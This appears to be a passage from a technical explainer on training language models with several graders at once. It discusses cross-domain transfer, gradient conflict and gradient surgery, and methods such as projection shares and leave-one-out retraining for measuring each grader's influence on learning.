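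Transfer was less symmetrical for agent training. It raised one coding score from 55.9% to 63.0%, but training on any of the other domains alone changed the score on a tool-use benchmark by less than a point. Training on all five domains raised the tool-use score to 60.7%, compared with 59.1% for agent training alone, but both coding scores were about two points lower than with coding alone.

In *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery*, Cai, Liang and colleagues (2026) found more conflict when they mixed math, graded by an answer checker, with chat, graded by a reward model. The gradients from the two tasks often pointed in partly opposite directions. Even a mixture with 90% math prompts gave worse math results than training on math alone, so changing the proportions didn't remove the interference.

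Within each module of the network, they then removed the part of each task's gradient that opposed the other's. This raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's average score from 40.4% to 44.9%, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's from 25.9% to 30.2%. The method changed the tasks' influence without changing the data mixture or the averaging rule.

The two papers used different models, tasks and starting points, so they don't establish when training on one domain helps another. Cai and colleagues report that math training usually makes the model's output less random while chat training makes it more random, which may partly explain the conflict.

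### Measuring a grader's influence

The simplest improvement on loss weight is to measure the size of each grader's gradient. The code can process each grader's episodes separately and use the split-batch method to remove the noise. This adds little computation if the code records each gradient's size before combining the gradients, but it needs extra memory. Measuring only one block, as Wu and colleagues did, reduces the overhead. If a grader has few episodes in a batch, its measurements also need to be averaged over many steps. The main weakness is that a gradient's size doesn't show whether the gradient helps, and Wu and colleagues found that size can be a poor guide to learning.

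Projecting each grader's gradient on the combined gradient takes direction into account. If $G = \sum_k g_k$, grader $k$'s share is

$$p_k = \frac{g_k \cdot G}{\|G\|^2}$$

These shares add up to 100%. In a two-dimensional example, let the test suite's gradient be $(4, 0)$ and the judge's $(-1, 1)$. The combined gradient is $(3, 1)$, so the test suite's share is 120% and the judge's is −20%. The judge's share is negative because its gradient points partly in the opposite direction to the combined gradient.

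With AdamW, the projection should use the actual step instead of the gradient. AdamW computes each step by dividing a running average of gradients by a separate scale for each model weight, so the code can keep a running average for each grader and divide them all by the same scales. For an 8-billion-parameter model, each average takes about 32 gigabytes at 32-bit precision. Noise again inflates a grader's share, because the grader's noise is also part of the combined step.

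Projection also describes only one step. In *One Step, One Lead*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared the angle between two domains' gradients with the damage that an update for one domain did to the other. The correlation was only about −0.2, and some updates did substantial damage even though the gradients were aligned. A measure based on how one update reversed the previous one's effect on token probabilities correlated better, at 0.40, though the 95% interval ran from 0.05 to 0.69. In the gradient audit by Zhang and colleagues, the gradients under each correction alone partly opposed each other in three ALFWorld batches, yet using both corrections gave the best final success there.

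Angles between total weight changes can also be misleading, because two changes can be almost at right angles and still improve the same skill. In *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model separately on four domains, and the resulting weight changes were almost exactly at right angles to each other. Yet math training raised science accuracy from 34.9% to 42.5%, more than half the gain from science training.

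Retraining without one grader directly measures that grader's effect on performance. The result includes transfer between tasks, clipping, the optimizer and everything that happens over later steps, but retraining takes a lot of compute. The joint run in *To Mix or To Merge* took about 10,000 GPU-hours. Leaving out each of its five domains in turn would take roughly 50,000 more if each run used the same amount, not counting repeats with other seeds. Branching from a checkpoint and training for fewer steps would take less compute, but the result would apply only to that stage of training.

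The developer must also decide what replaces the missing episodes. If other tasks fill their places, the comparison mixes the effect of removing one grader with the effect of additional training from the others. If the batch shrinks instead, a token-mean loss gives each remaining token a larger coefficient, unless the developer still divides by the original token count.

Even accurate results needn't add up to 100%, because training with different graders can improve overlapping skills. In *To Mix or To Merge*, the five separate runs of 400 steps each raised the AIME 2024 score by a combined 49 points, while the joint run of 1,000 steps raised it by 25. If two graders improve the same skill, leaving out either one may hardly change the score, while leaving out both would lower it considerably.
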